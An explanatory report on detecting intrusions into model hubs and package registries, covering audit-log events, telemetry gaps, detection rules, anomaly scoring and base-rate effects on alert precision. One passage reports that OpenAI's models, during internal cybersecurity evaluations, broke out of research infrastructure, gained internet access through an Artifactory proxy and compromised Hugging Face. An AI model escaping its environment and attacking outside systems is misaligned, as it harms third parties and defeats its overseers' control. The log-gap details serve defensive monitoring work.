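# Detecting intrusions into model hubs and package repositories from the events they record

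## What are model hubs and package repositories, and what does it mean to compromise one?

A model hub is a platform where people publish, store and download machine-learning models and datasets. The best known is the Hugging Face Hub, run by the company Hugging Face. A package registry is a public service that distributes versions of software packages, which are reusable pieces of code that programmers build into larger programs. Examples are npm for JavaScript and the Python Package Index (PyPI) for Python. The broader term "artifact repository" covers any store of built files, such as packages, models or container images (programs bundled with everything they need to run). Organisations also run private artifact repositories for their own staff, often using JFrog's Artifactory.

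Computers download and run files from these platforms, usually without anyone reading the files first. An intruder who controls a hub or repository can therefore reach many victims with a single change. The platforms' operators record logins, uploads, permission changes and other events, and security teams search those records for signs of intrusion.

Anyone looking for intrusions has a lot to search. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the Hub has over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces (web apps that users write and Hugging Face hosts). Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users in 2025. PyPI's front page lists 941,507 projects, 22.9 million files and 1.14 million users. In August, PyPI (2026) reported about 13 billion requests a day, including downloads, and said that it can no longer think of installs as people occasionally choosing a package, because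 automated builds and AI agents install so many. One and a half full-time employees handle PyPI's feature development, security reports and daily maintenance, and one more handles support requests.

According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of the Hub's model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, while about 86% of models have only ever been downloaded fewer than 200 times. The Hub had 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, so 1.5% is roughly 44,000. Only a few of the Hub's accounts would therefore be very useful to an intruder who wants to spread altered files.

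### One file, from upload to download

Suppose a university group publishes a language model on the Hugging Face Hub. One member uploads the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) using an access token, a secret string that stands in for a password. The Hub accepts the upload because the token is valid, but it cannot check who is using the token, so the group relies on its members to keep it secret. PyPI has publishing tokens, which let the holder upload new versions without logging in. It also offers trusted publishing, in which a registered build workflow proves its identity without a long-lived token. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 20% of the year's file uploads used trusted publishing.

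The Hub stores the weights in a repository, which here means a folder that holds one model or dataset with its full version history. An artifact repository such as Artifactory, by contrast, may hold everything a company uses. A scanner reads every file in the Hub repository at each new commit, or saved change. The scan can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and visitors see a warning if it finds a file unsafe. From this point the group and its users both depend on Hugging Face to serve the same file that the group uploaded.

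Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that a single call to from_pretrained() downloads a model's weights from the Hub and loads them. Unless the programmer asks for a particular version, the Hub's client software fetches the latest one, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. A programmer who inspected the model in March and downloads it again in June may therefore get a different file. In effect, the programmer trusts whatever the group that uploaded the model uploads next, along with anyone who steals the group's token.

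Many companies send requests for Hub files through a caching proxy, a private repository that fetches public files on request and keeps copies for internal users. JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work* explains that the first request for a file downloads it from the public source, and the next developer to ask gets the stored copy. JFrog's *Repository Management* calls such a proxy a "remote repository", a store of the organisation's own files a "local repository", and a single address that joins several of either a "virtual repository". JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* describes a similar set-up for models, in which staff point the ordinary Hub software at a company address that holds both unreleased in-house models and copies of public ones. The staff trust the proxy, its administrators trust the Hub, and the Hub's operators trust a token stored on a university laptop that none of these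 people has seen.

### Three kinds of compromise

An account, credential or system is compromised when someone controls it without authorisation. For hubs and repositories, it helps to distinguish between compromises of a publisher, of the platform operator, and of an organisation running a private repository.

When an intruder steals a publisher's account or token, the platform keeps working as designed. The intruder can release new versions under a name that people already trust, and can read any private models or data the account has access to. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook (2026) describes a PyPI case from July 2025 in which someone phished a login, created new tokens and uploaded two malicious releases of the num2words package. Such a theft harms the maintainer and anyone who installs the new version, whether directly or through an automated build. The damage is limited because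 a stolen account gives access only to its own projects, and a read-only token cannot alter anything. Thieves can also target many projects at once. In 2025, PyPI also dealt with a campaign that stole tokens through the automated workflows that many projects use to build their releases.

An intrusion into the platform's own servers can in principle affect every publisher and user. Someone with enough control there could alter files under any publisher's name, read private models and datasets, and collect the secrets that the platform's services use to connect to each other. In practice, an intruder may get much less. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the July 2026 intrusion into the company's production systems involved unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with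 public models, datasets or Spaces, and its checks of its own container images and published packages found no problems. It was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. That advice makes sense because a thief who steals a token from a platform's servers can later use it to act as the token's owner and so compromise an individual account.

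The takeover of a private repository or caching proxy first harms a single organisation. The intruder may gain access to unreleased models and internal packages, and may be able to alter what everyone else in the organisation downloads. JFrog's ordinary rules restrict such changes. Users cannot add new files to a proxy's store, according to JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, and they need a specific permission to replace an existing version of a model in a local repository. An intruder with administrator rights could grant that permission, and one who controls the underlying server may not need it. With the permission, uploading a model under an existing version number overwrites the earlier one, so the model can change while its version number stays the same.

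Private repositories also hold secrets. JFrog's *Resolve Hugging Face Models From Private Repositories* explains that Artifactory needs a Hub access token in its settings to fetch models from a private area of the Hub, so an attacker who controls the proxy can also gain control of a Hub account. A proxy for public files also needs some connection to the outside, which the machines behind it may lack. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure during internal cybersecurity evaluations, gained internet access and went on to compromise Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the models gained internet access through Artifactory, which was in use as a proxy for package registries. The takeover inside OpenAI and the intrusion at Hugging Face were thus parts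 of one incident, in which the compromise of a private repository led to harm outside the company that ran it.

The most common trouble on public platforms is a person uploading something malicious from their own account, which differs from the cases above because no one has lost control of anything. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending, Delivered Rust Infostealer* (2026) describes a repository posing as OpenAI's that reached first place on the Hub's trending list in May 2026 while delivering a program that steals passwords and other data. Hugging Face removed it after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. The victims may suffer just as badly as they would from a hijacked project, but the evidence available for detection is quite different. An impostor logs in to their own account, and a new account has no past behaviour to compare against, so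 most of the evidence is in the file and the false name. When a thief uses an established account, investigators can also compare the activity with the record of how its owner normally works.

Published figures often do not separate impostors' uploads from hijacked projects. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and handled 66% of them within four hours, but its review of the year does not break the reports down this way. The handling times measure how quickly staff dealt with reports, not how quickly anyone noticed the malware.

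### Why hubs are unusually exposed

A model hub does far more with what strangers upload than a package registry does. A registry can mostly just store files and hand them out. It has to inspect them a little (in 2025, PyPI hardened its upload process against malicious ZIP archives), but the code in a package runs mostly on the computers of the people who install it.

The Hub shows each dataset as a table that visitors can search and filter in the browser. To make this possible, it automatically converts the first 5 gigabytes of every dataset to a format called Parquet, unless the dataset already uses it, as Hugging Face's *Data Studio* describes. The company's own servers do this work ahead of time, and also compute statistics and store answers to likely queries, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer*. A stranger's upload therefore soon becomes input to a complicated program on the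 company's machines, and any flaw in that program is a flaw in the platform. Hugging Face's disclosure named the data-processing pipeline as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". The July intrusion began there, when a malicious dataset uploaded from an ordinary account led to a compromise of the platform.

Spaces go further, since their purpose is to run users' programs. They can host any Python application or container, and some can use powerful graphics processors. On the machines that host them, new programs presumably start and unfamiliar processes connect to the internet all day. These events are therefore poor signs of intrusion there, though they would be alarming on a bank's database server.

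People who download files are exposed too. Pickle, long the default format for weights in the PyTorch library, lets a file carry code that runs when someone opens it, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load such files only from people they trust. The newer safetensors format is safer, and Hugging Face's loading function uses it when available. Some models also come with custom Python code that the user must agree to run. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice across five model-sharing platforms and called running untrusted code at loading time a critical security concern. Hugging Face's datasets library no longer runs loading scripts by default, and Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* gives security as the reason.

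### Scanning, rules and anomaly detection

Defenders have three rather different ways of looking for trouble, and product descriptions often run them together.

The Hub scans the contents of uploads for malware and lists the outside functions that a pickle file calls, highlighting any that look suspicious. Hugging Face says this check is not foolproof. According to its *Third-party scanner*, JFrog built the scanner it supplies to the Hub to reduce false alarms, because code in model weights is not always malicious. Scanners also disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's Xray does not, and vice versa. A digital signature on an upload shows where the file came from, but a signed file can still be harmful.

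Rules match known attack patterns. A rule might flag any connection to an internet address that criminals have used before, or any new package whose name is one letter away from a popular one. This naming trick is called typosquatting, and PyPI now checks for it when somebody creates a project. Xray's database of known malicious models applies the same principle to files instead of actions. Rules are quick, and an analyst can easily see why one fired, but they only catch patterns that somebody has already seen or imagined.

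Anomaly detection compares new activity with a baseline, which is a model of the normal behaviour of an account, credential or machine. The detector produces an anomaly score, which measures how unlikely the activity is if things are normal. Suppose a publishing token has uploaded one release a month for two years, always from the same build service, and one night it uploads three releases from a network it has never used. Each upload may pass the scanner and match no rule, but the sequence is still unusual. It may also be the work of a maintainer on holiday fixing an urgent bug. The method's standing weakness is that unusual behaviour and hostile behaviour only partly overlap.

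In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose both rules and anomaly scores for monitoring software built on language models. The threats they list include the compromise of a model repository or registry. To detect hostile inputs, for example, they would use a rule that searches text for suspicious phrases and an anomaly score that measures how far a query is from past harmless ones. This is a position paper, so they don't measure how often either check would be right.

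In the num2words case, each method could have detected a different part of the attack. A content scanner might have recognised the malicious code in the two releases. A rule could have caught the phishing site, and PyPI did add a detector for phishing domains during the incident. Anomaly detection could have flagged the new tokens and unexpected uploads, provided the project's past releases were regular enough for the change to stand out.

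### From event to containment

Every stage after the file scan starts with a platform event, which is one recorded action, such as a login, a use of a token, an upload, a process start or a change of permissions. All the events available to a security team make up its telemetry. Later stages cannot examine an action that was not recorded.

The system produces an alert when an event matches a rule or an anomaly score passes a threshold. A single alert seldom proves much. Correlation groups events or alerts that share a credential, a machine or a period into one case, so that a strange login, a new token and a burst of downloads look more suspicious together than each would alone. Triage means deciding which alerts to investigate and how urgently. Analysts have traditionally done this by hand, and some companies now give part of the job to language models. Triage can come before or after correlation.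 Hugging Face used language models to triage its telemetry and separate real signals from daily noise, and correlating those signals exposed the July intrusion.

If the case ranks as severe enough, the system pages the person on call, interrupting them even at night. Paging is important because an accurate alert that waits in a queue until Monday gives the intruder the weekend to keep working, but it is easy to overlook because it involves no clever analysis. The July intruder moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. Among other repairs, the company later changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

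Containment means taking back control, and the steps depend on what the intruder controlled. For a stolen publisher account, staff revoke the tokens and withdraw the bad releases. Hugging Face had to remove the intruder from its clusters, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, including some replaced only as a precaution. Withdrawing a file from a public registry does not by itself delete the copies that caching proxies have already stored, so an organisation that fetched a bad release before the withdrawal may have to find and delete it in its own cache.

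## What events do these platforms record, and which of them change during an intrusion?

The events useful for detecting intrusions into a hub or repository are spread across several logs. They fall into four layers: account, repository, workload and control plane. An intrusion usually changes the events in several layers, but the owner of an affected account may be able to see only one or two of those layers.

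### Four layers of telemetry

Account events include logins, the creation of tokens and each use of a token. Hugging Face offers an audit log to organisations on its paid Team and Enterprise plans. The log records a login through a company's own sign-on system as org.sso_login and a request to approve a token as org.token_approval.authorization_request. According to Hugging Face's *Audit Logs*, each entry includes the person who acted, the type of action, a description of the change, the date and time, a location and an anonymised IP address.

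Repository events include uploads, downloads and deletions of stored files, and changes of visibility. Hugging Face's events include repo.create, repo.delete and repo.update_settings, the last of which covers a switch from private to public. GitHub, where many projects keep their source code and build their releases, records more types of repository event. Its *Audit log events for your organization* lists git.push for sending changes to a repository, git.clone for copying the whole repository and git.fetch for downloading recent changes. Anyone can also see some repository events on public registries, such as each release and its date.

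Workload events come from the machines that do the platform's work, such as the servers that convert datasets on the Hub. Examples include a process starting, a program reading a file, or a machine opening an external connection. The operator collects these events with monitoring software on each machine, and customers generally don't see them.

The control plane is the software that administers machines and permissions. It includes a cloud provider's identity service and Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers. Control-plane events include identity calls (a program looks up which account its credential belongs to), role changes and the appointment of new administrators. Some control-plane events also appear in customers' audit logs. Hugging Face records role changes as org.change_role, and GitHub records ip_allow_list.disable when someone turns off the list of internet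 addresses allowed to connect.

The layers overlap a little, and it doesn't matter much which one a borderline event is put in, as long as someone collects it. A company can have excellent records of logins but no records of the programs that run on its servers.

### One use of a token

GitHub records token use in unusual detail. According to its *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, when someone acts through a program instead of the website, the event contains a hash of the token, the type of credential and, where they apply, the token's permissions. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the token. The same token always gives the same hash, but recovering the token from the hash is impractical, so the log can identify a token without storing a usable copy. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced similar details for the keys that some users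 and build machines use instead of tokens.

The record below is invented, but the field names are GitHub's.

| Field | Value | What a detector can compute from it |
|---|---|---|
| action | git.push | How often this token pushes, and how often it clones |
| @timestamp | 14 March 2026, 02:14 UTC | Time since the last push, and distance from the usual working hours |
| actor | release-bot | How many other tokens the same account is using |
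| hashed_token | q7Vd… (shortened) | Everything else this token has done |
| programmatic_access_type | Personal access token (classic) | Whether the account normally uses another type of credential |
| token_scopes | repo | Whether the token has permissions that its owner never uses |
| repo | example-lab/tokenizer | Whether the token has pushed here before, and how many repositories it has touched in the past hour |
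| user_agent | git/2.43.0 | Whether the software behind the request is new for this token |
| actor_location.country_code | CA | Whether the country is new, and whether the token was active in another country minutes earlier |

Almost everything in the right-hand column has to be judged against earlier records. For example, a push at 02:14 from Canada is odd only if the token has never been used to push at night or from Canada.

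Suppose that release-bot has pushed about once a month for two years, or 24 times. That averages about 0.0005 pushes per 20 minutes, so a third push within 20 minutes would look very unusual. But pushes come in bursts, because someone who forgets a file will often push again a few minutes later. A better measure is how often the token has produced a burst like this before. The detector could also count repositories. If the token had only ever touched one repository and has cloned 14 others in the past hour, a forgotten file doesn't explain it. An anomaly detector combines several such measurements into a score.

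GitHub's own log cannot supply the two-year history because it keeps Git events for only seven days, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. If a token pushes once a month, the log will usually contain none of its earlier pushes. An organisation that wants a baseline for such a token has to store copies of the events elsewhere.

### What changes at each stage

An intrusion into a hub or repository can be divided roughly into five stages, although few intruders go through all of them and some repeat a stage many times. The table lists events likely to change at each stage, with a harmless reason for each change.

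| Stage | Events likely to change | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A login from a new country; a machine that processes uploads starts a command-line program or a download tool | A member is travelling; a software update has added a helper program |
| Credential theft | A program reads credential files or searches for stored secrets; one account reads many Kubernetes secrets within seconds | A deployment tool is loading its settings after a restart |
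| Lateral movement | One token appears at several addresses; an account makes its first identity call; someone gains a more powerful role | A build service has moved to new machines; an engineer on call has received temporary administrator rights |
| Altered release | A push or upload comes from an account other than the build service; someone replaces an existing version; someone removes a protection rule | A maintainer is fixing an urgent bug by hand while the build service is down |
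| Data removal (copying files out) | One token clones or downloads many repositories; a machine sends out far more data than usual; a private repository becomes public | A new employee is setting up a laptop; a backup is running; a research group is publishing its model |

These innocent causes are all plausible, and a large organisation may see several of them in one day. The build service is somewhat easier to monitor than a person because it should do the same thing every time. For a private model registry, Zhang and colleagues propose an alert whenever anyone other than the authorised build account pushes a model or changes a tag (a movable label such as "latest" that points to one version). They also propose comparing each model's hash with a trusted value before loading it. The alert should catch an attacker who publishes with a stolen personal token, but not one who controls the build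 account. It would also be triggered when a maintainer pushes an urgent fix from their own account.

If a private repository lets users replace existing versions, its security team also needs to compare replacements with permission grants. JFrog's software requires a specific permission to replace a version, so a grant of that permission followed by a replacement looks more suspicious than either event alone. The two events belong to different layers, so a team that searches only the upload records would see the replacement but miss the grant.

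Some organisations also compare builds with earlier ones. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises a discussion among 18 practitioners from 17 organisations. Participants suggested automating this comparison, but thought that a developer still has to judge whether a difference is suspicious. They also said that it is easier to judge someone's intentions from all their source code changes over time than from a single change, which gives little evidence.

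Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has published a mapping of each stage of the July intrusion at Hugging Face to rules that its customers can switch on. For the entry through a dataset-processing machine, the rules flag a server program that starts a command-line program or a downloader. For credential theft, they flag programs that collect stored secrets or read sensitive files.

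When the intruder uses the stolen credentials, the evidence then appears in the control plane. One of Elastic's rules flags rapid reads of many different Kubernetes secrets, and another flags an Amazon access token used from several addresses. A third flags an account's first call to GetCallerIdentity, an Amazon function that returns the identity behind a credential. An intruder may make this call to learn what a stolen credential can be used for, but many legitimate programs also make it when they start. Other rules in the mapping flag connections to unfamiliar destinations, new containers with excessive privileges and unexpected changes to an AI tool's settings.

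Elastic's mapping is a useful list of events to collect, but weak evidence that the rules work. Elastic replayed the intrusion with mock data based on public reports, and it doesn't claim to cover everything the intruder tried. The mapping also gives no count of false alarms, which a buyer would most want to know. Elastic expects some, and advises customers to adjust the rules for routine activity, such as repeated package installations on build machines, but to keep alerts on credential access and unusual connections even when an approved program is responsible.

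### What the records miss

Some events don't appear in any log that the affected customer can read. Hugging Face publishes a full list of the event types in its customer audit log, and the list doesn't include file uploads, file downloads or ordinary uses of a token. If a thief used a university group's token to upload altered weights, the group could find the change in the model's version history but not in the audit log. If the thief only downloaded a private model, neither would record it. Hugging Face's security team presumably has much fuller records, since an operator can observe every request to its servers.

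GitHub's log has narrower gaps. According to GitHub, the log includes API requests (requests from other software) and source internet addresses only if the organisation has enabled these options. Exports of Git events leave out pushes that began in a web browser or through an API, so if someone merges a proposed change on the website, the main branch changes but the export contains no matching push. Investigators therefore can't rely on Git events alone to find out who altered a branch.

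Short retention affects investigations as well as baselines. GitHub keeps most of an organisation's audit events for 180 days, but Git events for only seven. If a company learns of a token theft on the ninth day, GitHub can no longer supply records of the clones made on the first day, which may be the ones that matter most. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers keeps audit events indefinitely by default.

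Everyone else has to copy the events out in time. GitHub limits exports to 100 megabytes of compressed data or ten minutes of processing, and recommends continuously streaming anything large to an outside system. *Hugging Face Audit Logs*, documentation from the log-monitoring vendor RunReveal, describes how to fetch Hugging Face's log automatically at intervals. Storing the events also costs money. In the discussion that Lin and colleagues summarise, some practitioners wanted to keep all build data for as long as a project is alive, though they acknowledged that this is a lot of data.

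An outside copy also helps because an intruder with enough access may delete or alter the original. GitHub records some deletions, such as the deletion of logs from automated checks on a project's code. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events a client sent with the events the analysis system received. They propose this to protect performance data that AI agents learn from, but the same comparison would reveal missing security events.

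A complete record can also be hard to interpret. Both intruders and ordinary programs compress, encode or encrypt data, so a log may contain long strings that analysts can't read at a glance. Elastic notes that the intruder at Hugging Face often packed its data this way, which makes triage difficult without a language model. Network monitors can measure the timing, destination and volume of an encrypted connection, but not its content.

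An intruder who uses valid credentials may leave no gap in the records. When a thief uses release-bot's token, GitHub correctly records the account, the token and its permissions, but no field shows whether the owner agreed to the action. A company can compute a stolen token's hash and search for everything done with it, but only if it knows which token was stolen. The search helps greatly in working out the damage, though the results mix the owner's actions with the thief's, and investigators have to separate them by time, place and software.

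### How much of an attack can the records show?

In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*, Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these limits by running seven laboratory attacks modelled on real incidents. Two used PyPI packages with misleading names, two used npm packages, one used a tampered commercial program, one stole build credentials, and one introduced a tampered machine-learning model. The test machines ran Windows, Linux and containers. The researchers randomly scheduled harmless activity, including web browsing, software updates and code downloads, alongside the attacks.

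This produced about 590,000 records. The researchers reviewed them by hand and marked 2,919 that contained a known trace of an attack, such as an internet address or a package name. That is about 0.5%, but the share ranged from 0.03% in one of the npm attacks to 11% in the attack with the commercial program.

They then applied a fixed set of simple rules to the records, looking for five kinds of step: installation, authentication, download, outbound connection and the transfer of data out. Each attack had three or four expected steps, for a total of 27 across all attacks. Using every available log source, the rules found 13 of the 27 (48%). In the six attacks where single sources could be compared, the rules found 9 of 23 steps (39%) with the best single source and 12 with all sources combined.

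The paper's abstract reports a larger gain, about 1.6 times, from just two complementary sources, but that figure compares the best pairs in three attacks with the best single sources in six. In the three attacks that have both results, the best single source revealed 5 of 11 steps and the best pair revealed 7, a gain of about 1.4 times. Adding all the remaining sources still gave 7. This supports the researchers' view that the choice of sources matters more than their number, although three attacks are a small sample.

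The low percentages mostly reflect failures of the rules rather than a lack of evidence. Tan and colleagues checked all 14 missed steps against the raw records. In 10 cases the evidence was there but the rules had failed to match it, and in the other 4 the evidence was ambiguous. In one of the PyPI attacks, for example, the rules found only the installation. The records also showed Python programs that had received 274 megabytes and sent only 2.3, and that had opened remote-login connections, which normally come from a dedicated program. A person or a better detector could have noticed both.

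The researchers also counted traces by action, which better shows what is truly absent. Of the attackers' 47 individual actions, 37 left at least one marked trace. The other 10 took place only in a machine's memory or inside encrypted content. All 10 came from the middle of the attacks, where the attackers took 16 actions to explore a machine, collect files or take credentials. Only 6 of these 16 actions left a trace, compared with all 31 actions connected with getting in, running code, staying in place, hiding, contacting the attacker's server and sending data out. Only one of the 16 was credential theft, so the study provides little evidence of how visible that stage is.

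Joining the traces into one case was harder than finding them. The researchers tried to link consecutive steps through shared details, such as the same process or network connection, but could not follow any of the eight links from event to event. Four were based only on timing, with gaps of 2 to 40 minutes, and the other four were breaks of 1.8 to 145 hours. Two logs that describe the same activity are hard to correlate without a shared identifier, however detailed they are.

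Even so, when the rules required a later step as well as a first one, such as a package installation, the number of periods of harmless activity they picked out fell from 74 to 21, and all seven attacks remained among the candidates. The study is less clear about how often the rules were wrong. Its main results give perfect precision with full telemetry, but an appendix gives 50% for the tampered model, where the extra sources added two steps that weren't part of the attack.

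A bigger limitation for hubs and repositories is that Tan and colleagues left out attacks on a package repository's own infrastructure, including takeovers of maintainers' accounts, because these don't produce the machine and network records they set out to study. In the closest of their seven attacks, the attacker used stolen build credentials to reach an internal artifact repository and alter a file there. The rules detected only one of the attack's four expected steps, the authentication. The researchers attribute this mainly to missing control-plane records and recommend collecting identity and API events. But their own check found evidence of the download and the outbound connection in the logs they already had, so better rules would also have helped.

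## How does an anomaly detector turn events into alerts, and why are most of them false?

Scoring and correlation reduce a very large number of events to a few alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this in a simulated company of 200 people. Each day, about 422,500 events set off 4,732 signals (single suspicious observations), and correlating the signals left 85 alerts.

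In one scored period of a day and a half at a simulated company, 65 of 114 alerts concerned attacks. Few real security teams could expect such a high share, because the simulated company was attacked about 49 times a day. Real intrusions are rare, and that is a bigger reason why most alerts are false than any weakness in the software.

### Choosing what to watch

A detector can monitor an account, a token, a machine, a repository, or a pair such as one token and one repository. Monitoring something broad, such as a whole organisation, provides plenty of history but can hide an attack, because total downloads may barely change when an attacker uses one stolen token to copy 14 repositories. The copying is obvious in that token's own downloads, but many tokens are used so little that the detector has almost no history to learn from.

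The choice of baseline can matter more than the statistics. In Canale's simulation, 39 cases of bulk copying, such as someone reading a whole database table, escaped every detector that kept false alerts to a workable number. Canale then added a baseline for how many rows each account read from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar one for data flows between sites. These found 29 of the 39 cases and added no false alerts. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups and missed most of the unusual flows between sites. Canale designed this fix after seeing what the detectors had missed, so the result is weak evidence of how well a team would do without that knowledge. It suggests that a model hub should have a baseline for the volume each token downloads, since copying weights is also bulk reading.

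### Scoring new activity

The simplest baseline is an average count. Suppose that a token makes λ identity calls an hour on average. If the calls arrive independently and at a steady rate, the hourly count X follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(X = n) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n}{n!}$$

The detector adds up these probabilities for the observed count and every higher count. The smaller the total, the more unusual the hour. If the average is four calls an hour, about 11% of hours have seven or more calls, and about 0.002% have 15 or more.

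A first-seen check is simpler still. It stores the addresses, repositories or machines that an account has used and flags anything new. Elastic's rule for an account's first call to GetCallerIdentity works this way. Such checks need almost no tuning, but they do badly where new behaviour is common. Canale also ran detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of testers had posed as intruders. The checks for new behaviour fired 32,000 times a day, mostly because employees often log in to a machine for the first time. When limited to 100 false alerts a day, Canale's detectors found the testers only once.

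Peer-group comparison checks an account against others that do the same job, such as one build service against other build services. If a software update makes all of them busier, none stands out. The method depends on group members behaving alike, and someone has to keep the groups up to date.

A cumulative sum is good at catching small increases that last. If a token makes $x_t$ calls in hour $t$, the detector computes

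$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alert when the sum passes a limit. The allowance k sits somewhat above the normal average. With an average of four calls and k = 5.5, the terms added to the sum average −1.5 in ordinary hours, so it keeps returning to zero. If an intruder adds three calls an hour, the sum grows by 1.5 an hour on average and passes a limit of 15 after roughly ten hours. For example, hours with 7, 6 and 8 calls take it from 0 to 1.5, then 2, then 4.5. None of these hours would look odd alone. The drawback is the ten-hour wait, which is useless against someone who copies everything in the first hour.

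Sequence models learn which events usually follow which. A login, a search for stored secrets and a series of clones might each be ordinary but form an unusual sequence. Canale's sequence model flagged an event if it was not a likely successor to the account's previous two. Graph models record which accounts, machines and repositories interact, and flag unlikely links. Canale's neural network for spotting unlikely links ranked attacks less well, in every environment, than simply counting how many links each account or machine had.

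### New accounts, new habits and intruders in the baseline

A new token has no history, so almost everything it does is a first. One remedy is to start from its peers' average and give more weight to the token's own record as it grows:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{m\mu + n\bar{x}}{m + n}$$

Here μ is the peers' average, x̄ is the token's own average over n hours, and m is the weight given to the peers' average, measured in hours of the token's own history. If μ = 4 and m = 24, a new token that makes ten calls an hour has an estimated rate of 5.5 after eight hours and 9.25 after a week. At a rate of 9.25, the probability of 15 or more calls in an hour is about 5%, so the detector would probably ignore such an hour.

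Operators want this result if the token belongs to a busy program. But if a thief has had the token since its first day, the detector has learned to treat the thief's activity as normal, and the formula gives the same result. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists this among the basic problems of anomaly detection: an attacker can teach the system that illegitimate activity is normal.

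Operators can freeze a baseline, leave suspicious hours out of it or weight the peer average heavily, but each of these makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) found evidence that clean training data can improve detection. But to confirm that the data are clean, someone must first find any intruder activity in them.

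Legitimate changes to a system can make a detector's baseline much less reliable. In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) recorded 27,000 normal and 2,500 attack traces from cloud systems, covering 20 attack scenarios. They trained detectors on one set-up and tested them after a change of application, software version or cloud architecture. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks found, fell by 17% on average and by up to 34%. Retraining on some of the new data raised it by up to 27%, but the gain depended heavily on how much data they used and how they selected it. New data may also contain attacks, so the team running the detector has to check and label it before retraining.

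Canale found a smaller effect. A product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday raised one detector's false alerts from 30 to 35 a day. The effect may be smaller because changes in people's schedules disturb a baseline much less than a new version of the software that writes the logs does.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical platform has 50,000 credentials, each averaging four identity calls an hour. The detector counts each credential's calls every hour and raises an alert if the count is 15 or more.

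Under the Poisson model, a harmless credential has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of reaching 15 calls in a given hour. The platform checks 50,000 credentials every hour, so it raises about one false alert an hour, or 8,760 a year. If one intrusion a year produces three true alerts, only 3 of the year's 8,763 alerts are true, a precision of about 0.03%.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alerts. With a threshold of 20 calls, the Poisson model predicts only four or five a year, so precision would be about 40% if the intruder always made that many calls. However, the detector would miss an intruder who made 19.

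A worse problem is that real programs don't make calls at a steady rate. They start up, retry after errors and run on schedules, so their counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. Suppose the average is still four but the variance is eight instead of four, and the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a standard model for bursty data. A harmless credential then reaches 15 calls in 0.38% of hours, and the platform receives about 188 false alerts an hour instead of one. Raising the threshold to 20 still leaves about 12 an hour.

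Operators can choose a threshold from old logs instead of relying on either formula. This platform produces 1.2 million credential-hours a day (one credential-hour is one credential watched for one hour), so a few weeks of logs would be enough to estimate fairly well how often harmless credentials exceed each threshold. Choosing a threshold this way still assumes that next month will resemble the last few weeks.

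The detector in the Poisson example could add a second condition, so that an alert requires at least 15 calls and a network address that the credential has never used before. If a new address appears in 1 in 1,000 harmless hours, independently of the number of calls, only about nine of the 8,760 false alerts remain. If the intrusion always meets both conditions, three of about 12 alerts are true, so precision is about a quarter.

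### The base-rate argument

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. Let I mean that a credential-hour involves an intrusion, and A that the detector raises an alert. Precision is the probability of I given A:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\text{not } I)\,P(A \mid \text{not } I)}$$

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds of an intrusion after an alert are the odds before it, multiplied by how much more often the detector fires on intrusions than on harmless activity:

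$$\frac{P(I \mid A)}{P(\text{not } I \mid A)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(A \mid I)}{P(A \mid \text{not } I)}$$

The invented platform has 438 million credential-hours a year, three of which involve the intruder, so the odds that any given hour is intrusive are about 1 to 146 million. The call count fires on every intrusive hour and on 2 in 100,000 harmless ones, so when it fires, the odds rise 50,000-fold to 1 to 2,920. If the address check also fires, they rise another 1,000-fold to about 1 to 3. Intrusive hours are so rare that even when both checks fire, the alert is more likely false than true.

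Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000. People tend to ignore how rare a condition is when they interpret a test for it, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagined a site with a few dozen computers, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day that touch ten records each. A detector that caught every intrusion there, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, would be right in 66% of its alarms. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, it would still be right in 58%. But if the false alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be true, even if the detector caught every intrusion. The false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson's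 site was also much easier to protect than the invented platform, because intrusions made up a share of its activity almost 3,000 times larger.

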